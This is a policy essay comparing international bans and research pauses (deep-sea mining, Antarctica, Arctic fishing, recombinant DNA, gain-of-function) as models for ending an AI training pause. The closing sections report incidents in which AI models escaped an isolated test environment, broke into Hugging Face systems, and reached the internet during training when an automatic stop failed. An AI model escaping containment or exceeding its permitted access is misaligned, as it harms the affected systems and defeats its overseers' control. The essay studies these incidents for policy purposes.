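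The United States had never joined the Authority, so it had nothing to withdraw from. The company didn't have to give up its place there either. NORI and a sister firm that Tonga sponsors still hold exploration contracts with the Authority while TMC USA pursues the American permit. Greenpeace told the Council that the American application drew on data the two firms had collected under those contracts.

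In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The Authority's Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors about possible breaches in January 2026, and all reported none. NORI and its sister firm then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On July 18 the chamber told the Authority to clarify the inquiry for the two firms or give them the relevant information, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

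Days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) says the Council "rewarded" the parent company. But the 1994 Agreement requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan and couldn't finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. Several governments said the extension didn't prejudge the inquiry. The Council may have had little legal room to refuse, which would point to a fault in the rules more than to favoritism.

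An AI developer could likewise cooperate with a pause through one subsidiary while another sought permission from a government outside the agreement. The treaty would need to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one developer. It could also grant exceptions on the condition that developers not use the results elsewhere, though this would be hard to enforce once engineers had learned something useful.

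### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A company may gain or lose millions from a rule that costs each member of the public a few dollars, so the company has far more reason to organize. Regulation can also keep out competitors. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers had many trucks and where railroads faced less competition from them.

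Later economists thought this was too simple. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that officials balance several groups, so even a powerful industry rarely gets everything it wants. The US government then deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of many established firms, which is hard to explain if those firms controlled their regulators.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. Frequent meetings between officials and companies aren't enough to prove capture, because a regulator may need them to do its job.

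### The evidence at the Authority

The Authority has to organize mining and protect the marine environment from it. Its finances give officials a reason to favor mining, though this doesn't establish that they have acted on it. Member states pay the Authority's administrative costs only until it has enough income from other sources, and mining would be the obvious source. Contractors already pay $500,000 with an application to explore for nodules, as well as annual charges. In July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six of those had never paid anything.

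The commission also depends on contractors for data about the places they want to mine. Its chair told the Council in July that many contractors needed to explain better how their studies would support later assessments of environmental damage. The commission holds most of its meetings in private, partly to protect commercial secrets. The Convention forbids commission members to have a financial interest in seabed mining, but some have come from government agencies that hold exploration contracts. An official on a fixed salary at such an agency may have no financial interest in the legal sense and still want the agency's project to succeed.

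The most serious allegation concerns reserved areas. A company seeking an exploration contract normally has to identify two sites of similar value, and the Authority reserves one for developing countries or the Enterprise. In *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure on the Ocean Floor* (2022), The New York Times reported that the Authority's staff had given mining executives data identifying some of the most valuable reserved areas. Their company later gained access to such areas through small Pacific states that sponsored it. The Authority and the company both denied wrongdoing and said they had followed the rules.

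Critics also thought Michael Lodge, the British lawyer who led the secretariat from 2017 to 2024, was too close to the industry. He had appeared in a promotional video for the company that became The Metals Company. In 2023 a German minister accused him of interfering in the Council's debate about how to handle mining applications, which he denied. The following year, member states voted 79 to 34 to replace him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer.

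Carvalho has been more openly hostile to The Metals Company's plans and called unilateral mining a violation of international law. The change of leadership suggests that members could correct a secretariat they distrusted, but it took an election that comes only every four years. The election did not change the voting rules or the dependence on contractors' data. In July members also asked the new secretariat for clearer accounts of 19 legal cases involving former staff and of how it had moved money between funds. Carvalho said that staffing decisions had followed the rules.

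The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. If the newspaper's account of the data is right, the industry gained an advantage that the rules were meant to give to developing countries. But the Authority has never approved a mine, and a company that controlled its regulator would have little need to seek a permit from the US government. The industry probably had more influence over the secretariat and the exploration contracts than over the mining rules, where any Council member can object.

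### Delay as a way to block mining

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on seabed mining. The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, has complained that some governments allied with environmental groups are delaying the rules on purpose. Because adopting rules requires consensus, a government that opposes all mining can keep asking for more studies and standards, much as opponents of whaling could keep asking for more controls.

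The debate in July is consistent with this charge but doesn't prove it. African states wanted standards for inspections and electronic monitoring in place before anyone applied to mine, and Germany wanted more standards ready at the start. China answered that the list of standards required beforehand shouldn't grow indefinitely. Any of these positions could be sincere. Scientists know little about deep-sea ecosystems, and damage to them may be permanent, so a government that cares about the environment has good reason to wait.

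Some governments also have money at stake. Consultants have estimated that seabed mining could cost South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo hundreds of millions of dollars each in annual tax from mines on land. A country in that position could cite harm to the ocean to protect its own mining industry. If it succeeded, this would also be capture, because the rules would serve the competitors of the regulated companies.

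Supporters of mining also use delay. The Convention requires a general review of the seabed regime every five years, and the last one took place about a decade ago. China, Japan, India and Russia argued in July that a new review would take time and money away from work on the mining rules, and members postponed it again.

One way to test whether a government is stalling is to ask what evidence would change its position. In July, Vanuatu proposed a similar test, a transparent process for considering whether the science is good enough to support decisions. Members reached no consensus but agreed to discuss the proposal again. In an AI pause, each government could publish the test results that would lead it to accept a higher cap. A government could still change its mind later, but it would have to explain why.

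### A body that depends on the companies it has paused

An AI organization would be more exposed to capture than the Seabed Authority in some ways. Raising a cap from C to 10C could be worth many billions of dollars to the few companies able to use it, while everyone would share the added danger. The companies would also have most of the relevant evidence, including records of how their models were trained and the results of unpublished tests. Many people qualified to judge that evidence would have worked for those companies or hope to do so.

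The companies wouldn't all want the same rule. A developer close to passing a difficult test might support that test, because its competitors would stay under the cap for longer. Stigler thought established firms benefit from regulation in this way, and Chinese analysts already suspect American companies of seeking that benefit. An organization could therefore be captured even if it wrote strict rules.

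Dependence on companies also causes trouble if they lose interest. The commission's chair reported that many seabed contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. The Authority needs the contractors' data to write those rules, so delaying the rules reduces the data available for writing them. By the logic of the hold-up model, AI companies might similarly cut research on controlling larger models. An organization with its own laboratory and computing budget could keep that research going.

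### Safeguards and whether they work

The best evidence on funding and appointments comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

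An AI organization could copy this by collecting fees from all developers and choosing the testers itself. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a claim that a model is under control. An independent budget protects the staff only if the money arrives, so the parties could pay the first five years' budget into a fund when they sign.

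Rules on where staff may work next are harder to judge. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Yet *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that those who later left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. A permanent ban on joining AI companies would also put off many of the best candidates. A reasonable compromise might be to keep staff out of decisions about likely employers and require a year or two of paid leave before they join an AI company.

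Disclosing conflicts of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. An organization should still publish its experts' interests, but publishing test data and the reasons for a decision would be more useful, because outsiders could then check the work. The Seabed Authority is drafting a policy to protect whistleblowers, though observers complained in July that its Council had negotiated important decisions in private.

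A second panel of experts could check the first if both had access to the same models and neither depended on the companies for money. Its members would need to hold a range of views. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The organizers had chosen people who already thought the agency was too complacent, and many of the panel's more alarming claims turned out to be wrong. If companies chose one AI panel and supporters of a longer pause chose the other, governments could cite whichever report they preferred.

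## Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing, two bans with opposite defaults

Members of the Seabed Authority still argue about whether anyone may mine before the mining rules exist. The governments that banned mining in Antarctica avoided this argument by agreeing that the ban would stay until a legal regime for mining was in force. A more recent agreement keeps commercial fishing boats out of the central Arctic Ocean, but any one of its ten parties can end it in 2037.

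### The minerals convention that governments abandoned

In Antarctica, governments wrote the rules for mining before they banned it. A group of countries called the consultative parties manages the continent by consensus under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Between 1982 and 1988 they negotiated a convention on minerals (Dodds, 2021, *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*). It divided mining into prospecting, exploration and development, and would have created a commission, a scientific advisory committee and regulatory committees to control each stage. The convention provided a way to decide whether to allow mining and to regulate any that was allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, pointed out in 1989 that it wasn't written on the assumption that anyone would ever mine.

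The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. On May 22, 1989, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia, which has the largest claim, would not sign. In August, France joined Australia in calling for a mining ban instead.

Dodds thinks opposition to the convention had environmental, financial, economic and electoral causes. The tanker Exxon Valdez had recently spilled oil in Alaska, and Green candidates had just won seats in Tasmania. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau campaigned against the convention in France, and a petition his society helped organize gained 1.5 million signatures in under a year, according to ASOC's *World Park Antarctica*. Australian mining companies also disliked the convention, because they didn't want strict mining rules to set a precedent elsewhere.

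The consultative parties had spent six years on these rules, and the refusal of one government whose approval was required was enough to stop them. Some supporters of the mining convention, including the British official John Heap, believed its environmental conditions were stricter than those in the treaty that replaced it. Negotiators who want to settle the resumption rules of an AI pause before signing would also risk losing a finished text, since an election in Washington could undo it.

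That treaty is the Protocol on Environmental Protection, or Madrid Protocol. The parties negotiated it in just under a year, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. It is 18 pages long, compared with 63 for the convention, and the ban takes up one sentence. This supports part of the case for deferral, because governments can agree on a prohibition much faster than on a system of permits.

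The hardest part of the ban to agree on was how it might end. Delegates had planned to sign in June 1991, but the United States, alone among the 26 voting members, was not ready. Its chief delegate said "we simply needed more time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted to reconsider the procedure for amending the ban, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 June 1991 vol 193 cc984-6* (1991). On July 3 President George H. W. Bush accepted a revised procedure, which he said protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations", according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Statement Environmental Protection Protocol* (1991).

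### How Articles 7 and 25 work

Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to minerals except scientific research. Article 25 governs changes to the ban. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) works as follows:

1. The consultative parties can change the ban at any time if they all agree.
2. Fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any consultative party can call a conference to review it. The Protocol took effect on January 14, 1998, so this becomes possible in January 2048.
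3. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of all parties to the Protocol. The majority must include three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
4. The change takes effect once three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the 26.
5. Any proposal to change the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way of deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The regime must also protect the interests of countries on both sides of the disputes over territory.
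6. If an adopted change to the ban has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It is out two years later.

The voting rules loosen somewhat after 2048, but any one of the 26 original countries can still stop mining rules from taking effect. Stopping a conference from adopting the rules takes seven of those countries. Countries that became consultative parties after 1991 lose their individual vetoes.

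The right to leave is a more important change. Suppose a conference adopts mining rules in January 2049, with 22 of the 26 in favor, and Australia refuses to ratify them. The ban stays in force, but from January 2052 the other countries can give notice that they are leaving the Protocol, and the first could be out by January 2054. Neither the ban nor the new mining rules, which never took effect, would bind them. Australia might then prefer regulated mining to a Protocol that other countries were leaving.

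Before a country that wants to mine can use this exit, it has to persuade at least 19 of the other original countries, or 20 if it joined the group later, to vote for a complete set of rules. The clause therefore weakens a veto only when most governments have agreed on rules. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, a government can leave an AI pause on four months' notice whether or not anyone has written a resumption rule.

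Three years of waiting and two years of notice would be far too long for AI, but negotiators could shorten both periods. They could also fix a weakness in the Antarctic clause, which lets a state that leaves after a failed ratification go ahead with development without following any of the rules. An AI treaty could require that state to obey the rules the conference adopted, though a great power might not keep that promise after leaving.

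### A regime before the ban is lifted

The requirement for a mining regime falls between writing the resumption rules in advance and leaving them entirely to later. The parties agreed in 1991 that questions such as how clean a mine must be and who would inspect it had to be settled before mining starts, but they left the answers for later. They also agreed that the regime must be able to refuse permission as well as grant it. The equivalent in an AI pause would be a clause keeping the cap at C until a licensing system for larger training runs was in force.

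The clause prevents mining without rules, the outcome that worries critics of the seabed regime. But it also lets opponents of mining easily keep the ban by refusing to negotiate a regime. Opponents of the ivory trade did much the same when they let the work on a trade procedure expire. The Protocol sets no date for writing mining rules and gives nobody the job.

According to CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, the parties must agree on the mining regime by consensus. Under the protocol's text, however, a review conference could adopt the regime together with the amendment, by the majorities above. The difference is small in practice because all 26 original countries have to ratify the package. Dodds expects any attempt to lift the ban to lead governments back to something like the 1988 convention.

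Two other provisions make the mining ban harder to evade than the whaling ban. The Protocol forbids reservations, so no country can exempt itself when it joins, as Iceland did when it rejoined the whaling commission. The Protocol also provides for binding arbitration. A geological survey can serve science and mining equally well, and if two governments disagree about whether a project counts as research, either can take the dispute to a tribunal after twelve months. An AI pause with an exception for safety research would also need someone to decide which projects qualify.

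### The ban does not expire in 2048

Antarctica's mining ban has no end date. The Australian Antarctic Program calls the idea of a "50-year ban" ending in 2048 a common misconception and traces it to the provision for a review conference. The ban continues if no country asks for a conference in 2048, or if a conference meets and fails to agree.

People have mistaken the Antarctic mining ban for a fixed-term one since the treaty was new. In June 1991 the Los Angeles Times wrote of a proposed 55-year ban. Bush's *Message Senate Transmitting Antarctic Treaty* (1992), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, correctly described an indefinite ban that only unanimous agreement could change for at least fifty years. Readers could easily remember the fifty years and forget that the number referred to the unanimity requirement.

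The consultative parties have tried to correct the belief that the mining ban expires in 2048. They reaffirmed the ban in 2016 and again at their 2023 meeting in Helsinki. According to a US statement in the Daily Maverick (2024), the Helsinki resolution says that the prohibition "does not expire in 2048 or any other year". Three quarters of the consultative parties sponsored it. These declarations show what governments want now, but they don't amend Article 25. A future government could still call a conference, so it remains possible to lift the ban.

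Misunderstandings like this could do more harm in an AI pause, because a company that had prepared for a nonexistent end date might press its government to adopt it.

### A fishing ban that one country can end

The waters of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States surround an area of high seas in the central Arctic Ocean. Ice used to make fishing there impossible, but it has been retreating. The five coastal countries declared in 2015 that they wanted to prevent unregulated fishing, and in October 2018 they signed an agreement with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union. The agreement took effect on June 25, 2021. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023), in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, call it a rare example of precaution in managing fisheries.

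Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* allows the parties to let their boats fish commercially only under conservation measures set by a regional fisheries organization or temporary measures set by the parties themselves. The parties must also run a joint research program to find out whether the area has fish that boats could catch sustainably and how fishing would affect the ecosystem.

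The agreement sets out the steps from research to fishing. The parties meet at least every two years to review the science and decide, based on it, whether to start negotiating a new management organization. Once those talks have begun and the parties have agreed on ways to keep fish stocks sustainable, they can adopt interim rules that allow some fishing. Each step requires consensus. If the parties disagree about whether a question is procedural, any one of them can require consensus by declaring it a matter of substance.

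Fishing might be able to start without following this path. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area, and the agreement accepts measures from organizations that "have been or may be established". The commission could therefore apparently open its part to fishing without the consent of all ten parties. In 2025 the parties asked their chair to work out a way of cooperating with it. Negotiators of an AI pause should check whether some other body could already authorize what they are restricting.

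The Arctic fishing agreement has an initial term of sixteen years, ending in June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months ahead. A single objection ends the agreement for everyone when the current term expires. A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice without giving a reason, but the agreement stays in force for the others.

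So the default changes over time. Until 2037, a cautious country can keep the ban by refusing to allow any fishing, but when the ban comes up for renewal, a country that wants to fish can end it by objecting. Under the earlier model of defaults, countries that want strict fishing rules should try to get them adopted well before 2037, because countries that want loose rules will be in a stronger position as the date approaches.

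If governments do nothing at the end of the term, Finke's AI pause lapses but the Arctic ban continues. A government that wants to end the Arctic ban has to say so publicly and accept the blame. The same rule in an AI pause might deter a government that only weakly prefers to resume development. It probably wouldn't deter the United States or China if either thought it was about to gain a decisive lead.

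### Research without a management body

The joint research has begun slowly. By June 2025, four years after the agreement took effect, the scientists were still developing standard methods for collecting data and listing the analyses they would need for reliable advice. The area had little or no mapping and monitoring, according to CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025). The governments praised the scientists for extensive progress, while the scientists' chair asked them for more ships, staff and other resources. The meeting's agenda had no item on starting talks about a new management organization.

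The parties also missed a June 2024 deadline to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, which is done to learn whether a commercial fishery would be sustainable. At that year's meeting they put off the decision. WWF, which attended as an observer, thought a delay was better than weak rules. A year later the draft still had many disputed passages, including those on who would approve a country's fishing plans and whether inspectors could board boats at sea.

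A working group met again in Tokyo in February 2026 to look for consensus, according to the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), which represents Inuit peoples. ArcticToday's *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China and the US working* (2026) reports that the parties were still developing the rules when they met in Brussels that June. Russia has taken part in every annual meeting since 2022, even though its war in Ukraine has disrupted other Arctic cooperation. That is encouraging for an AI pause, which would have to survive bad relations between Washington and Beijing, though very little has been at stake in these meetings.

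Because the parties missed the deadline, exploratory fishing is still forbidden. They therefore lack one of the best sources of evidence about whether fishing would be safe, much as developers under an AI cap would lack evidence about larger models. The Arctic agreement does at least set conditions for an exception. Exploratory fishing must be small, limited in time, and have a sound scientific purpose. The country that allows it must first notify the other parties, who can comment, and then monitor the boats and report the results.

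These conditions would suit a single training run above an AI cap fairly well, if negotiators added rules on storing or deleting the model afterwards.

### The two bans compared

| | Antarctic mining | Central Arctic fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The ban continues indefinitely | The ban runs to June 2037, then renews every five years unless a party objects |
| Who can block resumption | Any consultative party before 2048; afterwards, any of the 26 from 1991 | Any party while the agreement lasts, except perhaps where an existing fisheries organization has authority |
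| Who can end the ban alone | Nobody | Any party, when the agreement comes up for renewal |
| What must exist before activity resumes | A binding mining regime that can refuse permission | Conservation measures while the agreement lasts; if it expires, only general fisheries law |
| Way out for a dissatisfied state | After 2048, if an adopted change to the ban is not in force within three years, leave on two years' notice | Leave at any time on six months' notice, or object to renewal |

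While the Arctic agreement is in force, fishing can't start until there are rules for it, but the agreement can expire before those rules exist. If Japan objected to an extension in 2036 and no management organization existed the following June, boats could start fishing under the law of the sea's general duties of conservation and cooperation. The parties promised to arrange a smooth transition to any new agreement, but they have to negotiate that agreement first. In Antarctica, the lack of a mining regime is a reason for the ban to continue.

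### Why the parties accepted these terms

The Antarctic terms gave each camp something it needed. Australia and France got a ban with no end date and could veto any change to it. The United States got a way to reopen the question, and eventually a right to withdraw from the ban if a few countries blocked a change that most had approved. The terms also promised both the countries with territorial claims and those that rejected the claims that no mining regime would ignore their interests.

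The governments also wanted to repair their relations with each other. The dispute over mining had broken the consensus by which they ran the continent, and developing countries at the UN were demanding a say. Dodds writes that Britain signed as much to restore that consensus as to save Antarctica. With mining banned, the consultative parties could stop arguing about who would get the minerals.

In the Arctic, the coastal countries presumably cared most about keeping foreign fleets from catching fish that might also swim in their own waters. China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were concerned that a permanent ban might shut them out of a new fishery. They agreed to wait sixteen years, after which they could decide whether to continue the ban. The agreement doesn't affect any party's right to propose a management organization.

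Both bans were easier to agree on because there was little commercial interest in either activity. The Arctic parties wrote in the preamble that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon and that it was too early to create a management body. Nobody was mining Antarctica, and supporters of the minerals convention saw it as a precaution. No government had to close a mine or keep a fleet in port, and none could be sure whether strict rules would later help or hurt it. Countries could therefore accept long bans and many vetoes without giving up much.

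For the same reason, it is hard to tell how well either design works. The Antarctic ban has lasted since 1998, but no company has been ready to mine in that time, so a badly designed ban might have lasted as long. Low interest may also explain why Arctic researchers have struggled to get ships. Under the hold-up argument, governments have little reason to pay for studies of a fishery that may never exist, and even less if other parties can veto the fishery.

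In June 1991 the United States objected to the terms for ending a ban on Antarctic mining, an industry that did not exist, and held up a treaty that 25 other countries were ready to sign. Negotiating the terms for ending an AI pause would probably be harder, because companies would already have spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for larger models and governments would know who was ahead.

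## Research pauses and the rules written to end them

Scientists and companies have sometimes paused their own research, and a few took only months or even days to write the rules for resuming it. They usually had far fewer parties to satisfy than the governments that banned whaling or mining. The best-known case is a halt that biologists called in 1974.

### The recombinant DNA letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and spread genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance.

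In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* titled "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The halt was to last until they had evaluated the hazards better or had "adequate methods" for preventing the spread of recombinant DNA molecules.

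The signatories left others to decide what was adequate. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. The arrangement was a deferred exit, with a vague condition and a committee that didn't yet exist. But the halt covered a small part of biology and disrupted little research at first, because the techniques were so new, and as far as anyone knows, nobody broke it.

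In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met and argued for three days at the Asilomar conference center in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt, wanted to end it without elaborate rules. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone, and that outsiders would regulate the field if scientists didn't. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

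The participants at Asilomar had expected that failing to agree would lead to a continued voluntary halt or unrestricted research. The lawyers persuaded them that it would probably lead to legislation by people who knew little biology, which hardly any of them wanted.

### Containment in place of a halt

The Asilomar statement let most of the postponed work resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, though it advised against a few experiments altogether. The NIH committee turned this principle into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

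The guidelines had two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. The middle level, EK2, required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

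Researchers could partly make up for a lower level on one scale with a higher level on the other. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, they needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines still prohibited several kinds of experiment, including cloning genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

The biological scale depended on bacteria that nobody had made when the Asilomar meeting ended. Some participants thought making a weakened strain would take weeks, but NIH didn't certify one until 1976. Some experiments that the rules allowed had to wait. An AI treaty might face the same delay if it tied a higher cap to a control technique that researchers expected to finish soon.

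NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977, specialists in gut infections met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. NIH scientists then tested one of the combinations that had worried the letter's signatories. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria in a P4 laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. From 1980, most experiments with the standard strain needed only P1, and by 1982 NIH had dropped the last outright prohibitions, though its committee still had to review some experiments.

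The mouse experiment would have been impossible under a complete halt. The P4 level gave scientists a place to do the dangerous version of the work and find out how dangerous it was. A plain cap on training computation provides no such place, but governments could allow a few larger training runs in secured facilities and loosen the general cap depending on the results. They would first need to be more confident that they could contain a capable AI system than anyone has reason to be in 2026.

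The historian Susan Wright disputes that evidence drove the loosening. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that biologists lobbied to head off legislation, that fear of foreign competition hurried the changes, and that the reassuring studies covered only some of the hazards. No known epidemic has come from this work, which supports the decision to relax the rules. But the people who made that decision couldn't have known this in 1979, and guessing correctly wouldn't refute Wright's point about motives.

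### Who was missing at Asilomar

The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda so that the meeting could finish its work on laboratory safety. This probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that the people who decided how research would resume hadn't discussed some of the main reasons others might object to resuming it.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. NIH both promoted and regulated the research. Its guidelines bound only the institutions it funded, and companies followed them voluntarily.

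In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone an insulin gene, and it broke the rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the breach from a journalist months later.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, wasn't satisfied with NIH's assurances. In 1976 it halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents who didn't work in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The case is a counterexample to the view that the public would always vote for a longer pause. The board's recommendations were close to the NIH rules, but its approval carried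 weight with residents who distrusted the scientists.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none of them. In 1978, however, the US health secretary required NIH to add more non-scientists to its committee and local safety committees to include people from outside their institutions. Britain had already created an advisory group with seats for trade unions and the public. In both countries, scientists had settled the basic approach before most of these outside members were added.

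### Pathogen research and the 2014 funding pause

Disputes over research that could make viruses more dangerous have been much harder to settle. After two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt in January 2012. They did not end it until a year later.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including one with anthrax. It stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread through the air among mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The White House said the pause would last until a broad review had produced a new policy, but set no end date and no test for resuming.

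The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, ran the review. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The board reported in May 2016 that only a small part of this research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance for federal agencies in January 2017, and the health department published its own framework on December 19 of that year, the day the pause ended.

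The experts took 19 months to give their advice, and officials took another 19 to turn it into a rule. The president changed midway through. Finke's five-year term would have to allow time for both steps.

Under the 2017 framework, a panel of officials from several fields reviews a proposed experiment before the government pays for it. The panel asks, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether the laboratory can do the work securely. These questions require judgment, so the framework left most of the decision to the panel's members. The health department didn't publish their names, and it approved two bird flu projects without announcing the approvals. Outsiders learned of them from the journal Science in 2019.

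The panel also saw only the proposals that the funding agency sent it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in January 2023 that three proposals had reached the panel in five years. That could mean little research met the definition, or NIH applied the definition too narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which without seeing the proposals that NIH did not send.

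During the pause, NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue as exceptions. These exceptions made a general halt easier to tolerate, as exceptions for methyl bromide did under the ozone treaties. They may also have reduced the pressure to finish the new policy.

### The 2025 suspension and its deadline

The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, made the old framework politically hard to defend. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before that, President Trump signed an order requiring a replacement within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make an infectious agent more harmful or easier to spread, with serious consequences for society. The suspension was to last "at least until" the new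 policy was complete.

The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. The suspension stayed in force because the order continues it until officials finish writing the policy. The White House therefore faced no automatic penalty for missing the deadline.

Researchers had to stop before anyone had settled exactly what was forbidden. NIH asked its grant holders to report any work that might qualify and suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which many scientists hadn't expected a gain-of-function rule to cover. A pause that starts before its resumption rules exist still needs a precise description of what must stop. A cap on training computation is easier to describe precisely because it is a number.

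### OpenAI's August pause

AI companies have stopped some of their own work too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

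OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to isolate research systems better and extend automated monitoring. They reviewed research jobs one by one and restarted each when it met the new requirements, giving priority to safety research. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

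OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This is a sensible sequence, and governments could copy it when raising a cap in steps. But the company didn't say how much evidence would be enough. By September 11, customers were using Astra, and heavy demand for it had already led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

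### Eleven days in September

On September 20 a configuration error let an OpenAI research model reach the internet during training and send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an automatic stop had failed, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". In August the company had promised clearer rules about who could stop a run or approve restarting it.

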